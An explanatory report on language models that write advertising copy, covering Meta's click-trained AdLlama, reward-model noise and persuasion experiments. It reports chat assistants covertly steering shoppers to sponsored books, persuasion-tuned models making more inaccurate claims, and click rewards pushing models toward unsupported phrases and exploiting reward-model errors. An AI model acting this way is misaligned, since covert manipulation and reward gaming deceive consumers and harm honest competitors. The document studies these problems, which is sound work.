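# Aligning language models that write advertising and marketing copy

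## How language models came to write advertisements, and whose interests are at stake

An online advertisement usually consists of a few lines of text, an image or video, and a link to a landing page, where the advertiser sells something. Until recently a person wrote the text, either the shop owner or a copywriter at an agency. Since 2023 the companies that sell advertising space have offered their customers language models, which are programs that learn to continue or rewrite text by training on very large amounts of it. These models now draft and reword large numbers of advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection of $513 billion for worldwide spending on online advertising in 2025, about 63% of advertising revenue across all media.

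Aligning a language model means shaping its behaviour so that it does what people want. In most uses, the model has to satisfy the person who typed the request. Advertising copy also has a reader, who did not ask for the text and whose behaviour the advertiser hopes to change.

Automatic copywriting is older than language models. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces it from templates, where a person wrote "Purchase Your Dream" and software filled in "Vehicle", through programs that copied whole sentences from the landing page, to neural networks that compose new ones. Copied sentences stay consistent with the landing page, but newly composed ones can contain invented content, which Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 work the survey covers, found in roughly 5 to 10% of generated texts.

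### One advertisement, from draft to screen

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced free text and image generation for advertisers in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The text tool, Text Generation, is part of Ads Manager, the site where advertisers set up their campaigns. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, illustrate it with a bookstore. The advertiser types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model returns several rewordings, which may stress a selling point or add a creative touch. The advertiser selects which to use, edits them, writes others by hand, or requests more. The advertiser can use up to five versions and doesn't have to accept any of the model's. Here, the advertiser keeps the original and three of the model's versions.

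Meta's delivery system then shows the different versions to different people and favours the ones that perform best. Language models have begun to do this part of the work too. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, described a new system that uses the content of ads and a user's preferences together to predict the best ad for each person. A consumer scrolling through Facebook sees one of the bookstore's four sentences without knowing that the other three exist.

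Agencies and large advertisers often create ads through their own software, which talks to Meta's over an interface called the Marketing API. The sample output in Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2025) is worth a close look. The advertiser's line is "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". Two of the four suggestions are:

- "Get your dream LED TV at an unbeatable price! Buy now and save big!"
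- "Get an LED TV at a low cost! Cheap, high-quality options are available."

The original line doesn't mention quality or what other shops charge. The tool can also draw on the advertiser's previous ads and business page, which in a real case might contain some support. But none of the steps that Meta lists compares a suggestion with evidence about the television. Meta gives no warranty that the text is accurate and makes the advertiser responsible for previewing it. An ad created this way stays paused until the advertiser activates it, so the advertiser has a real chance to catch a bad line. However, an advertiser who rejects any one of the suggestions has to create the ad again with the feature switched off, which is a reason to let a doubtful line through.

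### Which platforms offer this, and how many advertisers use it

Meta said on a call in July 2026 that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI creative tools. The trade publication PPC Land gives the first-quarter figure as 8 million, double the number some months before. Two years earlier, AdExchanger reported that more than 1 million advertisers had used the tools in a month, by Meta's count. On Meta's call at that time, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that in the long term advertisers would only need to give Meta an objective and a budget.

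Some newer tools write ads based on how earlier ads performed. In June 2026 Meta started offering selected advertisers a workspace that identifies which ads are performing, generates new ones on that basis and tests them. The company describes this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Meta also announced that text generation would extend to the words inside images, again drawing on past performance, according to PPC Land. By October Meta was testing better conversational guidance for its AI tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*).

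Google offers a setting for a whole campaign under which its AI writes headlines and descriptions from the landing page, the web domain and the advertiser's current ads, according to a Google help page quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Advertisers can steer the output with rules in their own words, a feature Google opened to all advertisers in February 2026. *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* (Grover, 2026) includes the sample rule "don't imply our products are cheap", which protects the brand. An advertiser could also write a rule against unproven claims, but would have to think of it. Google's *Asset Studio is entering a new era of AI-powered creativity* (2026) presents another tool, which generates text, images and other material from a marketing brief, brand guidelines, a website and the advertiser's goals. Google's *A new generation of ads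 for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduces ad formats built with Gemini models, which the company is testing in its conversational search.

Google says that Gemini generated nearly 70 million "creative assets" for two of its campaign types in the last quarter of 2025. This figure and Meta's show that use is routine, but not how much advertising text a model wrote, because Meta's count includes image tools and Google's creative assets need not be text.

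### Clicks, purchases and the difference between them

An *impression* is one showing of an advertisement to one person. The *click-through rate* (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. A *conversion* is the action the advertiser wants after the click, usually a purchase or a sign-up. The *click-through conversion rate* (CTCVR) is conversions divided by impressions, so it depends on both how often people click and how often they convert after clicking.

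Suppose the bookstore also sells online and runs two versions of its ad. The numbers are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clicks | 3,100 | 3,300 |
| CTR | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Purchases | 62 | 54 |
| CTCVR | 0.062% | 0.054% |

Version B gets more clicks, but version A leads to more purchases. The table doesn't show why. B may promise something that the landing page doesn't deliver, so people click, look and leave, or it may attract people who are only curious.

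It can't even settle whether A really sells more. A gap of 200 clicks is about two and a half times what chance alone would typically produce with counts of this size. A gap of 8 purchases is well within the range of chance. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for working with CTR: they describe it as a proxy for the true goal, purchases per impression, which is much noisier because purchases are rare. (They call that goal "conversion rate"; it is the CTCVR of the table.)

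Neither rate measures whether the buyer was happy with the purchase. If someone buys a television because the ad called its price unbeatable, then finds it cheaper at another store the next day, the sale still counts as a conversion.

### How a model learns to write copy

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It picks up grammar, facts and the style of advertisements, but it is not yet good at carrying out requests such as "reword this".

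In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to produce answers like them. Meta made the first model behind Text Generation this way, training a version of its Llama 2 model to imitate ads that a larger language model had rewritten under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For an improved version, Meta added examples from human contractors. A model can't learn from imitation alone which of two decent ads is better.

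For that, developers use *preference tuning*. Human raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, which makes a *preference pair*. Since raters can't sit beside the model through millions of attempts, the developer trains a second model on the pairs to stand in for them. This *reward model* gives any text a score, *r*. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

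P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A when the two scores are equal. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The last step is *reinforcement learning*. The writing model produces a text, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely over many rounds. The scores reflect only the raters' choices between paired texts, so if raters liked lively copy and never checked it against the product, lively copy scores well whether or not it is true.

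Developers of advertising models can do without raters because the audience's behaviour already gives some indication of which ads work. Jiang and colleagues built their pairs from past Facebook ads, marking the text with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as the better one. In a large trial, the resulting model, AdLlama, raised advertisers' CTR by 6.7% over the imitation model. The idea dates back at least to 2019, when Hughes and colleagues used predicted CTR as the reward. The survey by Murakami and colleagues also includes an early sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues (2021) added a term to their reward to discourage attractive but unsupported phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site", and when they left it out, the share of texts with unfaithful claims rose significantly.

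### Who gains, and who can lose

The *advertiser* wants profitable sales, and some advertisers have more reason than others to be honest in pursuing them. A bookstore that depends on regular customers loses business if it disappoints them, while a seller who plans to disappear in a month has little to lose.

The *platform* depends on advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $63.1 billion of it came from ads. On the July call, Zuckerberg said that businesses using Meta's ad systems pay only when Meta achieves results for them, so the platform earns more when people respond more. Its interests mostly match the advertiser's, but they differ when the "result" is a click, because a click that leads to no sale costs the advertiser money and still earns the platform money. A platform would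 also suffer if people came to distrust its ads, but that harm comes slowly, and no single ad causes much of it.

The *model provider* trains the writing model and wants advertisers to use it. Meta and Google are both the provider and the ad platform. Elsewhere, the provider may be a separate company that never sees the ads or the complaints. A provider can pass the risk of what its model writes on to advertisers. From October 30, 2026, Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for the edits its AI makes to their ads, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*.

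*Consumers* want to hear about things worth buying and to get what the ad described. When the product is good and the ad accurate, they and the advertiser want the same thing. *Honest competitors* lose sales to a rival whose copy promises more than the product delivers. They can also lose visibility, because a delivery system that favours ads people respond to will favour the exaggerated ad if people click on it, which pressures other advertisers to exaggerate too. Neither group takes part when the advertiser chooses options in Ads Manager.

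Advertising is meant to influence readers, and none of this makes that wrong. *Persuasion* gives people true information or an open appeal and leaves the judgment to them, as when the bookstore mentions that it stays open late on Saturdays. *Deception* gives them a false belief that bears on their choice, for instance that every novel is half price when only a few are. *Manipulation* exploits a weakness in their judgment instead of informing it. It can do this without any false statements, for example by playing on parents' fears about what a weekend without books does to a child. Reasonable people will disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

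In the television example, suppose the seller asks for livelier copy and the model writes "an unbeatable price". The seller approves the line, and the platform's delivery data show that it draws the most clicks. The model has followed its instructions, and the seller and the platform both have what they wanted, but if the shop next door charges less, the ad has misled its reader. Developers need to build a model that sells without wronging the people who read its ads, and they need some way to tell whether they have succeeded.

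## Measuring how far machine-written copy moves consumers

An advertisement that changes nobody's behaviour earns its advertiser nothing and does its readers little harm, so it helps to know how strongly machine-written copy moves people. The easiest way to find out is to ask them which ad they prefer. It takes more work to give them a real choice with something to gain or lose, and the most work to run the ads among ordinary users and count their responses.

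### What people say they prefer

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between ads for an invented phone called Xphone. In their first study, 400 paid online workers saw four one-line ads. Two were aimed at people high in openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity and a taste for novelty, and two at people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. In each pair, one line was written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already surpassed, and the other came from an earlier academic study of targeted advertising. The GPT-3.5 lines received 51.1% of the choices and the human lines 48.9%. The paper describes this as parity with human experts, but the comparison covers only two lines from each source.

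The second study, with 800 people, used complete ads with pictures. Each participant saw one machine-made and one human-made ad built on the same appeal. Overall, participants chose the machine-made ad 59.1% of the time. The machine-made ads did best with appeals to authority, such as expert endorsement (63.0%), and to consensus, meaning the product's popularity (62.5%). Appeals to reasoning about the phone's features came next (59.5%). For appeals to scarcity, such as "limited time only," the figure was 51.5%, no different from chance. Participants' comments suggest that they distrusted urgency whether a person or a machine had written the ad.

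It's hard to say how much of this was due to the writing, because an image generator drew the pictures for the machine-made ads, and about a third of the comments praised their colours or how well picture and text went together. Eight hundred people is a decent sample, but they judged only four pairs of ads, so a different copywriter on the human side, or a less lucky pick by the researcher who selected the machine's entries, could have changed the result.

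After choosing an ad, participants guessed which one AI had made, and 58.4% guessed right. Those who guessed right had chosen the AI ad 50.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who guessed wrong. The paper treats this 21.2-point gap as a penalty for recognisable AI origin. It argues that AI ads still win because 50.3% is more than the 40.9% that human ads got overall. But the AI ads had no real advantage among participants who guessed right, since 235 of them preferred the AI ad and 232 (49.7%) preferred the human one.

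The gap also doesn't show that recognition caused the drop. The ads had no labels, and people guessed who wrote them after choosing one, so some may have decided that the ad they liked must be the human one. To measure the effect of an AI-origin label, researchers would have to show the same ad with and without the label to randomly chosen people.

### Choosing a book with a chat assistant

Stating a preference has no consequences for the participant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead let people choose something they expected to receive. They ran two experiments with 2,012 regular eBook readers, and preregistered both by fixing their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant picked one Kindle title from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored,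 and in most conditions they did not tell participants. A person choosing at random would therefore take a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
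| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

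Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias received a zero.

The chat format by itself had little effect, since the difference between the first two rows is within the range of chance. The instruction to persuade did move people, and it worked about equally well with all five models. An assistant that hid its intent was a good deal less effective but still steered far more people than the search page did, and hardly anyone could say which books it had promoted.

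The label and the warning together lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence that labels don't work, because the standard errors are also consistent with a fall of 12 points, and the two groups came from separate experiments about two weeks apart. Still, more than half of the people who had read the warning took a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments. Disclosure could also affect trust. Tang and colleagues, whose work Meguellati and colleagues review, found that people often missed undisclosed ads in a chatbot's answers and trusted the chatbot less when the ads were disclosed.

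Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The paper presents this as a sign of genuine conviction, on the grounds that more people would have taken the dollar if the assistant had talked them into books they didn't want. But the test is weak. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most participants in every condition took the dollar. They evidently didn't care much about their book, which may also have made them easy to steer.

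After the researchers explained the sponsorship, participants could change their minds. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, a drop of roughly one-seventh. It hardly changed among users of the search page.

Salvi and colleagues also sorted the models' tactics into eleven types, six that promote a book and five that play down its rivals. In the plain persuasion condition, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes 65 points more often, and made plausible claims about a book's reception that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue 43 points more often. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an invented award, were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

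The tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. These are correlations, because the models picked their own tactics. A reviewer looking only for outright falsehoods would have found little to object to.

These results all come from a chat assistant, so the 61.2% is weak evidence about the effect of an ad in a feed. The assistant described the competing books as well as the sponsored ones, and it could answer the shopper. An advertiser on Facebook controls one short text, which the reader didn't ask for and can't question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's political opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

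### Clicks and sales in the field

In October 2024, Ju and Aral (2026, *Collaborating with AI Agents*) had 2,234 participants create ads for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and didn't know which. Independent raters scored the human–AI teams' text about 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of all-human teams, and their images 0.14 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, showing them to people who had not signed up for an experiment. The ads drew 4,932,373 impressions and 7,546 clicks.

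The trial showed no clear difference in performance between the two kinds of team. The estimated CTR was about 1% lower for the human–AI ads, but the data are consistent with anything from 6% lower to 4% higher.

Each extra point on the text rating was associated with about 3.5% higher CTR. The human–AI teams' lead of a third of a point would therefore correspond to a gain of roughly 1%, too small for a trial of this size to detect. Using only the ads from human–AI teams, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) found that text rated one standard deviation higher predicted a 7.0% higher CTR. In both analyses, readers' judgments of quality were only weakly related to clicks.

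A person decided what to submit in both groups of the trial, so none of the ads were purely machine-written. GPT-4o is also an old model now. AdLlama's 6.7% gain in click-through rate suggests that a model trained on clicks can do more, although AdLlama's trial compared it with another language model.

Sales are harder to influence, or at least harder to measure. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven randomised experiments that a large international online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024, five of which have detailed sales data. The retailer employed one of the paper's authors.

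| What AI did | What the control group got | Change in sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered questions before purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Refined and translated search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, often short or missing | +2.1% |
| Wrote push messages to phones | Human-written messages | +1.6% (not significant) |
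| Rewrote the titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

The two rows closest to advertising copy are the only two without a detectable effect on sales, though there may have been one. The push-message trial covered 13.7 million people, but only about 0.16% of them bought anything, so a 1.6% effect on sales couldn't be distinguished from zero. Only about 40% of the treatment group received machine-written messages, which would also have diluted any effect. Clicks on the messages rose by 3.1%. The rewritten Google titles got fewer views and clicks than the originals. Fang and colleagues think the model, which wasn't tuned for advertising, left out keywords that shoppers search for.

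With the new product descriptions, sales rose by 6.5% among English-language products that previously had fewer than 50 words of description. There was no significant gain for products that already had longer descriptions. This suggests the new text worked more by telling buyers what the product was than by persuading them. If it had oversold the goods, returns should have risen, but they fell by 3.9%, and by 11.4% for the push messages. Returns are an imperfect check, since many people won't bother to send back a cheap item that disappoints them.

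In the workflows where the researchers could compare shoppers, those with fewer past purchases responded more strongly. They may have had more to learn from the text or been easier to persuade, but the sales figures don't show which.

A much larger number comes from Meta. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise human-written promotional messages. A second model, trained on the results of past experiments, ranked the versions to guide the revisions. In the main trial, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 emails, 40 machine-refined and 10 human-written. The best machine-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. The increase was 46.7% in a further trial with push notifications and 36.2% in another with a different email.

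But this compares the best of forty with the best of ten, and the best of a larger batch will tend to be better whoever writes it. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human one, and at least two of those were human-written, so at most half of the forty machine-refined emails did. The gain came from producing many versions and finding the good ones in a live test. The ranking model could not have found them by itself. The email it ranked first finished 43rd, and it ranked the eventual winner 19th. Opening an email also often doesn't lead to a sale, and Lee and colleagues do not report purchases.

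### Tailoring copy to the reader

Measured gains from having a model tailor ads to each reader have so far been small, though many people worry about the practice. In Meguellati and colleagues' first study, open-minded people shown the machine-written line meant for them rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among everyone else. Anxious people shown the line meant for them gave a lower rating than everyone else (3.77 compared with 4.15), though that difference could be due to chance.

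Hackenburg and colleagues made a more extensive attempt at tailoring. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained models on personal details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point, while the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. At the retailer, about 2.7 million different push messages replaced some of the roughly 2,000 standard ones, so the 3.1% rise in clicks could have come from the tailoring, the new wording or both.

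Salvi and colleagues give some reason for caution. Linking a book to the shopper's tastes was one of the few tactics that predicted a sponsored choice, even though the sponsored books were a random selection. A real advertiser could match the product to the person first. A large advertising platform also knows far more about its users than a short questionnaire can collect. (The pairing in Ju and Aral's personality study matched the AI agent to its human co-writer, so it isn't evidence about tailoring ads to readers.)

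### Persuasion and accuracy in political messages

The most thorough evidence on how optimising a model for persuasion affects its accuracy comes from politics. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, and recorded their opinions before and after. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

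To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open-weight Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't significantly change persuasion.

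A plain instruction could reduce accuracy more than the reward model did. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was more persuasive than any other strategy. But when a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

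The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that persuasive models make more claims, and more of those claims turn out wrong as the model adds more material.

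If advertising works the same way, developers could remove false claims and lose few sales, but it may not. A short ad may contain only one or two checkable claims, compared with about 22 in the most persuasive political conversations, so the ad's effect can depend on a single statement. A reader who wrongly believes that a television is half price has a direct reason to buy it, and removing that claim may lose the sale.

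### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Experiments may overstate how far copy moves consumers, because participants are paid to read it. People on X clicked about 1.5 times per thousand impressions, and many who didn't click probably never took in the text. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, since few people may choose to hold a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

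In the bookstore example, version A got 3,100 clicks from 100,000 impressions. Suppose 2,100 of those clicks came from people who liked the picture or already knew the shop, and 1,000 came from people who had read the sentence. A rewrite that gets 20% more clicks from readers adds 200 clicks, which raises the total by only 6.5%.

A forced choice also inflates small differences. Someone who must pick one of two ads will choose on even a slight preference, so a 59–41 split can arise even if neither ad would have made anyone stop scrolling. In a feed, people who don't click on an ad usually ignore it.

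After the click, the purchase also depends on the landing page, the price and the delivery charge, which a new sentence in the ad doesn't change. The measured effect also depends on what the machine-written text is compared with. The retailer's chatbot was compared with a notice that no help was available, and its Google titles with titles that sellers had written to attract searches.

The platform's delivery system may show two versions of an ad to different kinds of people, so a difference in clicks can reflect the audience as well as the words. Ju and Aral therefore interpret their click results as conditional on X's algorithms.

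### What to measure before release

A team with a new copywriting model needs to test its copy in a live pilot that randomly assigns people to texts, rather than rely on a preference panel or another model's predictions. The comparison text should be whatever the advertiser would otherwise have run. The share of people assigned to each text should stay fixed during the part of the trial used to measure the effect. In their two smaller trials, Lee and colleagues judged each message on the first batch, before their system began sending the apparent winners to more people.

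The pilot also has to be large enough. A common rule of thumb for the number of impressions each version needs is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the current rate and d the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For the bookstore, detecting a 5% improvement on a CTR of 3.1% takes about 200,000 impressions per version. Detecting the same relative improvement in purchases per impression, from 0.062%, takes about 10 million. A single shop will rarely reach that, so the provider has to pool results from many advertisers.

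Clicks alone would miss most of what matters to the reader, so the pilot should also record purchases, returns, refunds and complaints. It should keep recording them well after the sale; Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year. It should report results separately for inexperienced buyers, who responded most at the retailer and may be the easiest to mislead.

The team should count the factual claims in the old and the new copy, and calculate the share of claims in each that the advertiser can support. It needs both measures because the political experiments show that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time, and sales figures would reflect only the gain in persuasion. The team should do this check before the pilot, because the people who see the pilot's ads can actually buy the product.

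If the ads will carry a "Sponsored" or AI-origin label, the team can randomise the label as well, and ask a sample of readers afterwards whether they noticed it and what they thought it meant. It can also borrow the debriefing from the book experiment by telling some buyers what the ad exaggerated or left out, offering them a refund, and counting how many accept.

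## Training on clicks and purchases: what the reward measures

Clicks and purchases recorded during a pilot can also be used for training. *Performance feedback* is a training signal taken from what an audience does, such as clicking or buying, instead of from raters' judgments. Meta's AdLlama is an unusually well-documented example. Jiang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, and they describe it in enough detail to show what a text needed to score well.

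### How Meta turned old ads into a score

Before Facebook offered machine-written text, advertisers could enter several versions of an ad's text using Multiple Text Optimization. Jiang and colleagues collected ads made with this tool, keeping English body texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had each received at least 2,000 impressions. They paired versions of the same ad that differed only in the body text, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as better. This gave them about 7 million preference pairs of human-written texts.

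Pairing texts from the same ad removes much of the variation in click rates that the copy doesn't cause. People click on restaurant ads and property ads at very different rates regardless of the copy, so much of what a model learned from comparing texts across ads would be about the product being advertised. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model to predict each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts.

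The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with clicks in place of raters' choices. The more one text's score exceeds the other's, the greater its predicted chance of getting the higher CTR. Training minimises the average of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the model gave the text that won. A winner given a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the total, and one given a 10% chance adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. On pairs kept out of training, the finished model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

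Both texts in a pair advertise the same thing. If both call a television's price unbeatable, the pair contains no information about whether that is true. If only one does, and it gets more clicks, the reward model learns to score "unbeatable" more highly. The score depends only on the words, so the claim scores the same whether or not another shop charges less.

A missing click is also hard to interpret. An ad that states the television's price, $899, lets people who can't afford it scroll past. This is good for them and saves the shop the cost of their clicks, but it lowers the ad's CTR, so the ad may lose to a vaguer version. Training on CTR can therefore penalize useful information even when every version is accurate.

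### How the score trains the writing model

AdLlama began as the improved version of Meta's imitation model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jiang and colleagues trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. PPO tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y) ]

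- π is the writing model, which training changes. π_ref is a fixed reference copy that training leaves alone.
- x is a request, drawn from a set of about 5.5 million human-written ad texts, and y is the text that π writes in reply.
- E means the average over many requests and replies.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that π gives to different texts have moved from those of π_ref. It is zero when the two models behave identically.
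- length(y) is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text.
- β and α are weights that the developers choose.

The reward includes a length penalty because the model otherwise drifted towards long texts. The KL penalty discourages the model from abandoning its original style. For any one text, it equals β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. If a text has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

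Even with this penalty, training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Leaving the length term aside, the formula has an exact best solution, in which the odds of writing text y₁ instead of text y₂ equal the original odds multiplied by e^((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β). If readers' clicks favor one phrasing over another by 57 to 43, the score gap is about 0.28. If β were 0.1, which is an invented value, the multiplier would be about 17, so a model that originally used the two phrasings equally often would end up using the favored one about 17 times as often as the other.

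Developers usually stop well before that point. Jiang and colleagues found that PPO could keep raising the score, but after a while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. They attribute this to *over-optimisation*, in which the writing model exploits errors in the reward model. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used a ranking model to guide revisions. The first round improved the texts, as scored by a second ranking model trained on separate experiments, but further rounds lost part of the gain.

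To choose a stopping point, Jiang and colleagues monitored the texts with another reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and collected a small number of human preferences. These checks should catch gibberish but are less likely to catch exaggeration, because if exaggerated texts win clicks throughout the data, both reward models will score them highly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, found that with a click reward but no penalty for unsupported phrases, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free".

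### What the trial measured

Jiang and colleagues then compared AdLlama with the improved imitation model by randomly giving one or the other to each of 34,849 US advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. The advertisers' CTR was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. The trial gives much clearer evidence that AdLlama helped than of how much it helped. Based on the standard error, the relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 13%.

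Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But each extra variation also gives Facebook's delivery system another text to choose from, so part of the gain in CTR may have come from the wider choice rather than better sentences. However, the CTR covers every ad an advertiser created during the trial to prompt some action, including ads with no machine-written text, which would dilute the effect.

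In the trial, Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, impressions, ads and variations. They did not measure whether the texts were true, whether anyone complained, or whether people who clicked went on to buy and keep the product. The things they say a future model might balance against performance include creativity, following the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy.

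### How often a click label is wrong

A minimum of 2,000 impressions sounds generous until one counts the clicks. Suppose that one text has a true CTR of 3.1% and the other 3.3%, the same gap as in the trial. With 2,000 impressions each, they should get 62 and 66 clicks. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is

√(2,000 × 0.031 × 0.969 + 2,000 × 0.033 × 0.967) ≈ 11 clicks

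The true difference is 4 clicks, or 0.36 standard deviations, so the better text gets more clicks about 64% of the time (counting a tie as half). More than a third of such pairs would have the wrong label.

| Impressions per text | Chance of ranking 3.3% above 3.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 20,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

The reward model's 57% is better than it looks, because the unseen pairs contain wrong labels too, and even a perfect model would score well below 100%. If every pair were like the one above, a perfect model would score 64%. The real maximum must differ, because many pairs have more impressions or a wider gap, and Jiang and colleagues do not estimate it.

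Random errors also tend to cancel out when the same pattern appears in many pairs. If "free" raises clicks a little in 50,000 ads, the reward model can learn that from very noisy labels. It is much less likely to learn that a certain detail matters to people buying one kind of hiking boot, since few pairs would show it. This suggests that a click-trained model will learn stock phrases more reliably than it learns what makes one product worth buying, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

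### When the two texts reach different people

Collecting more impressions doesn't make two texts comparable if they had different readers. According to MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, Facebook's system serves whichever combination of texts it expects to do best. Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in CTR directly to the body text because the rest of the ad is identical, but that follows only if the audiences were also alike.

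A small difference in audience can make one of two equally good texts look better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that habitual clickers click on either ad 5% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time. If habitual clickers make up half of the first text's audience and 40% of the second's, the CTRs will be 3.5% and 3.2%. That gap comes entirely from the difference in audience, and it is wider than the one between AdLlama and the imitation model.

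*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how often audiences differed in 181,890 tests from 2025 in which advertisers compared two or more campaigns on Meta's platforms. Meta randomly decides which campaign each user may see, but its delivery system still picks who within each group sees the ad. The researchers compared these audiences on age, gender and other characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a person's likely response to ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a group from whom Meta withheld it, the figure was 0.16%.

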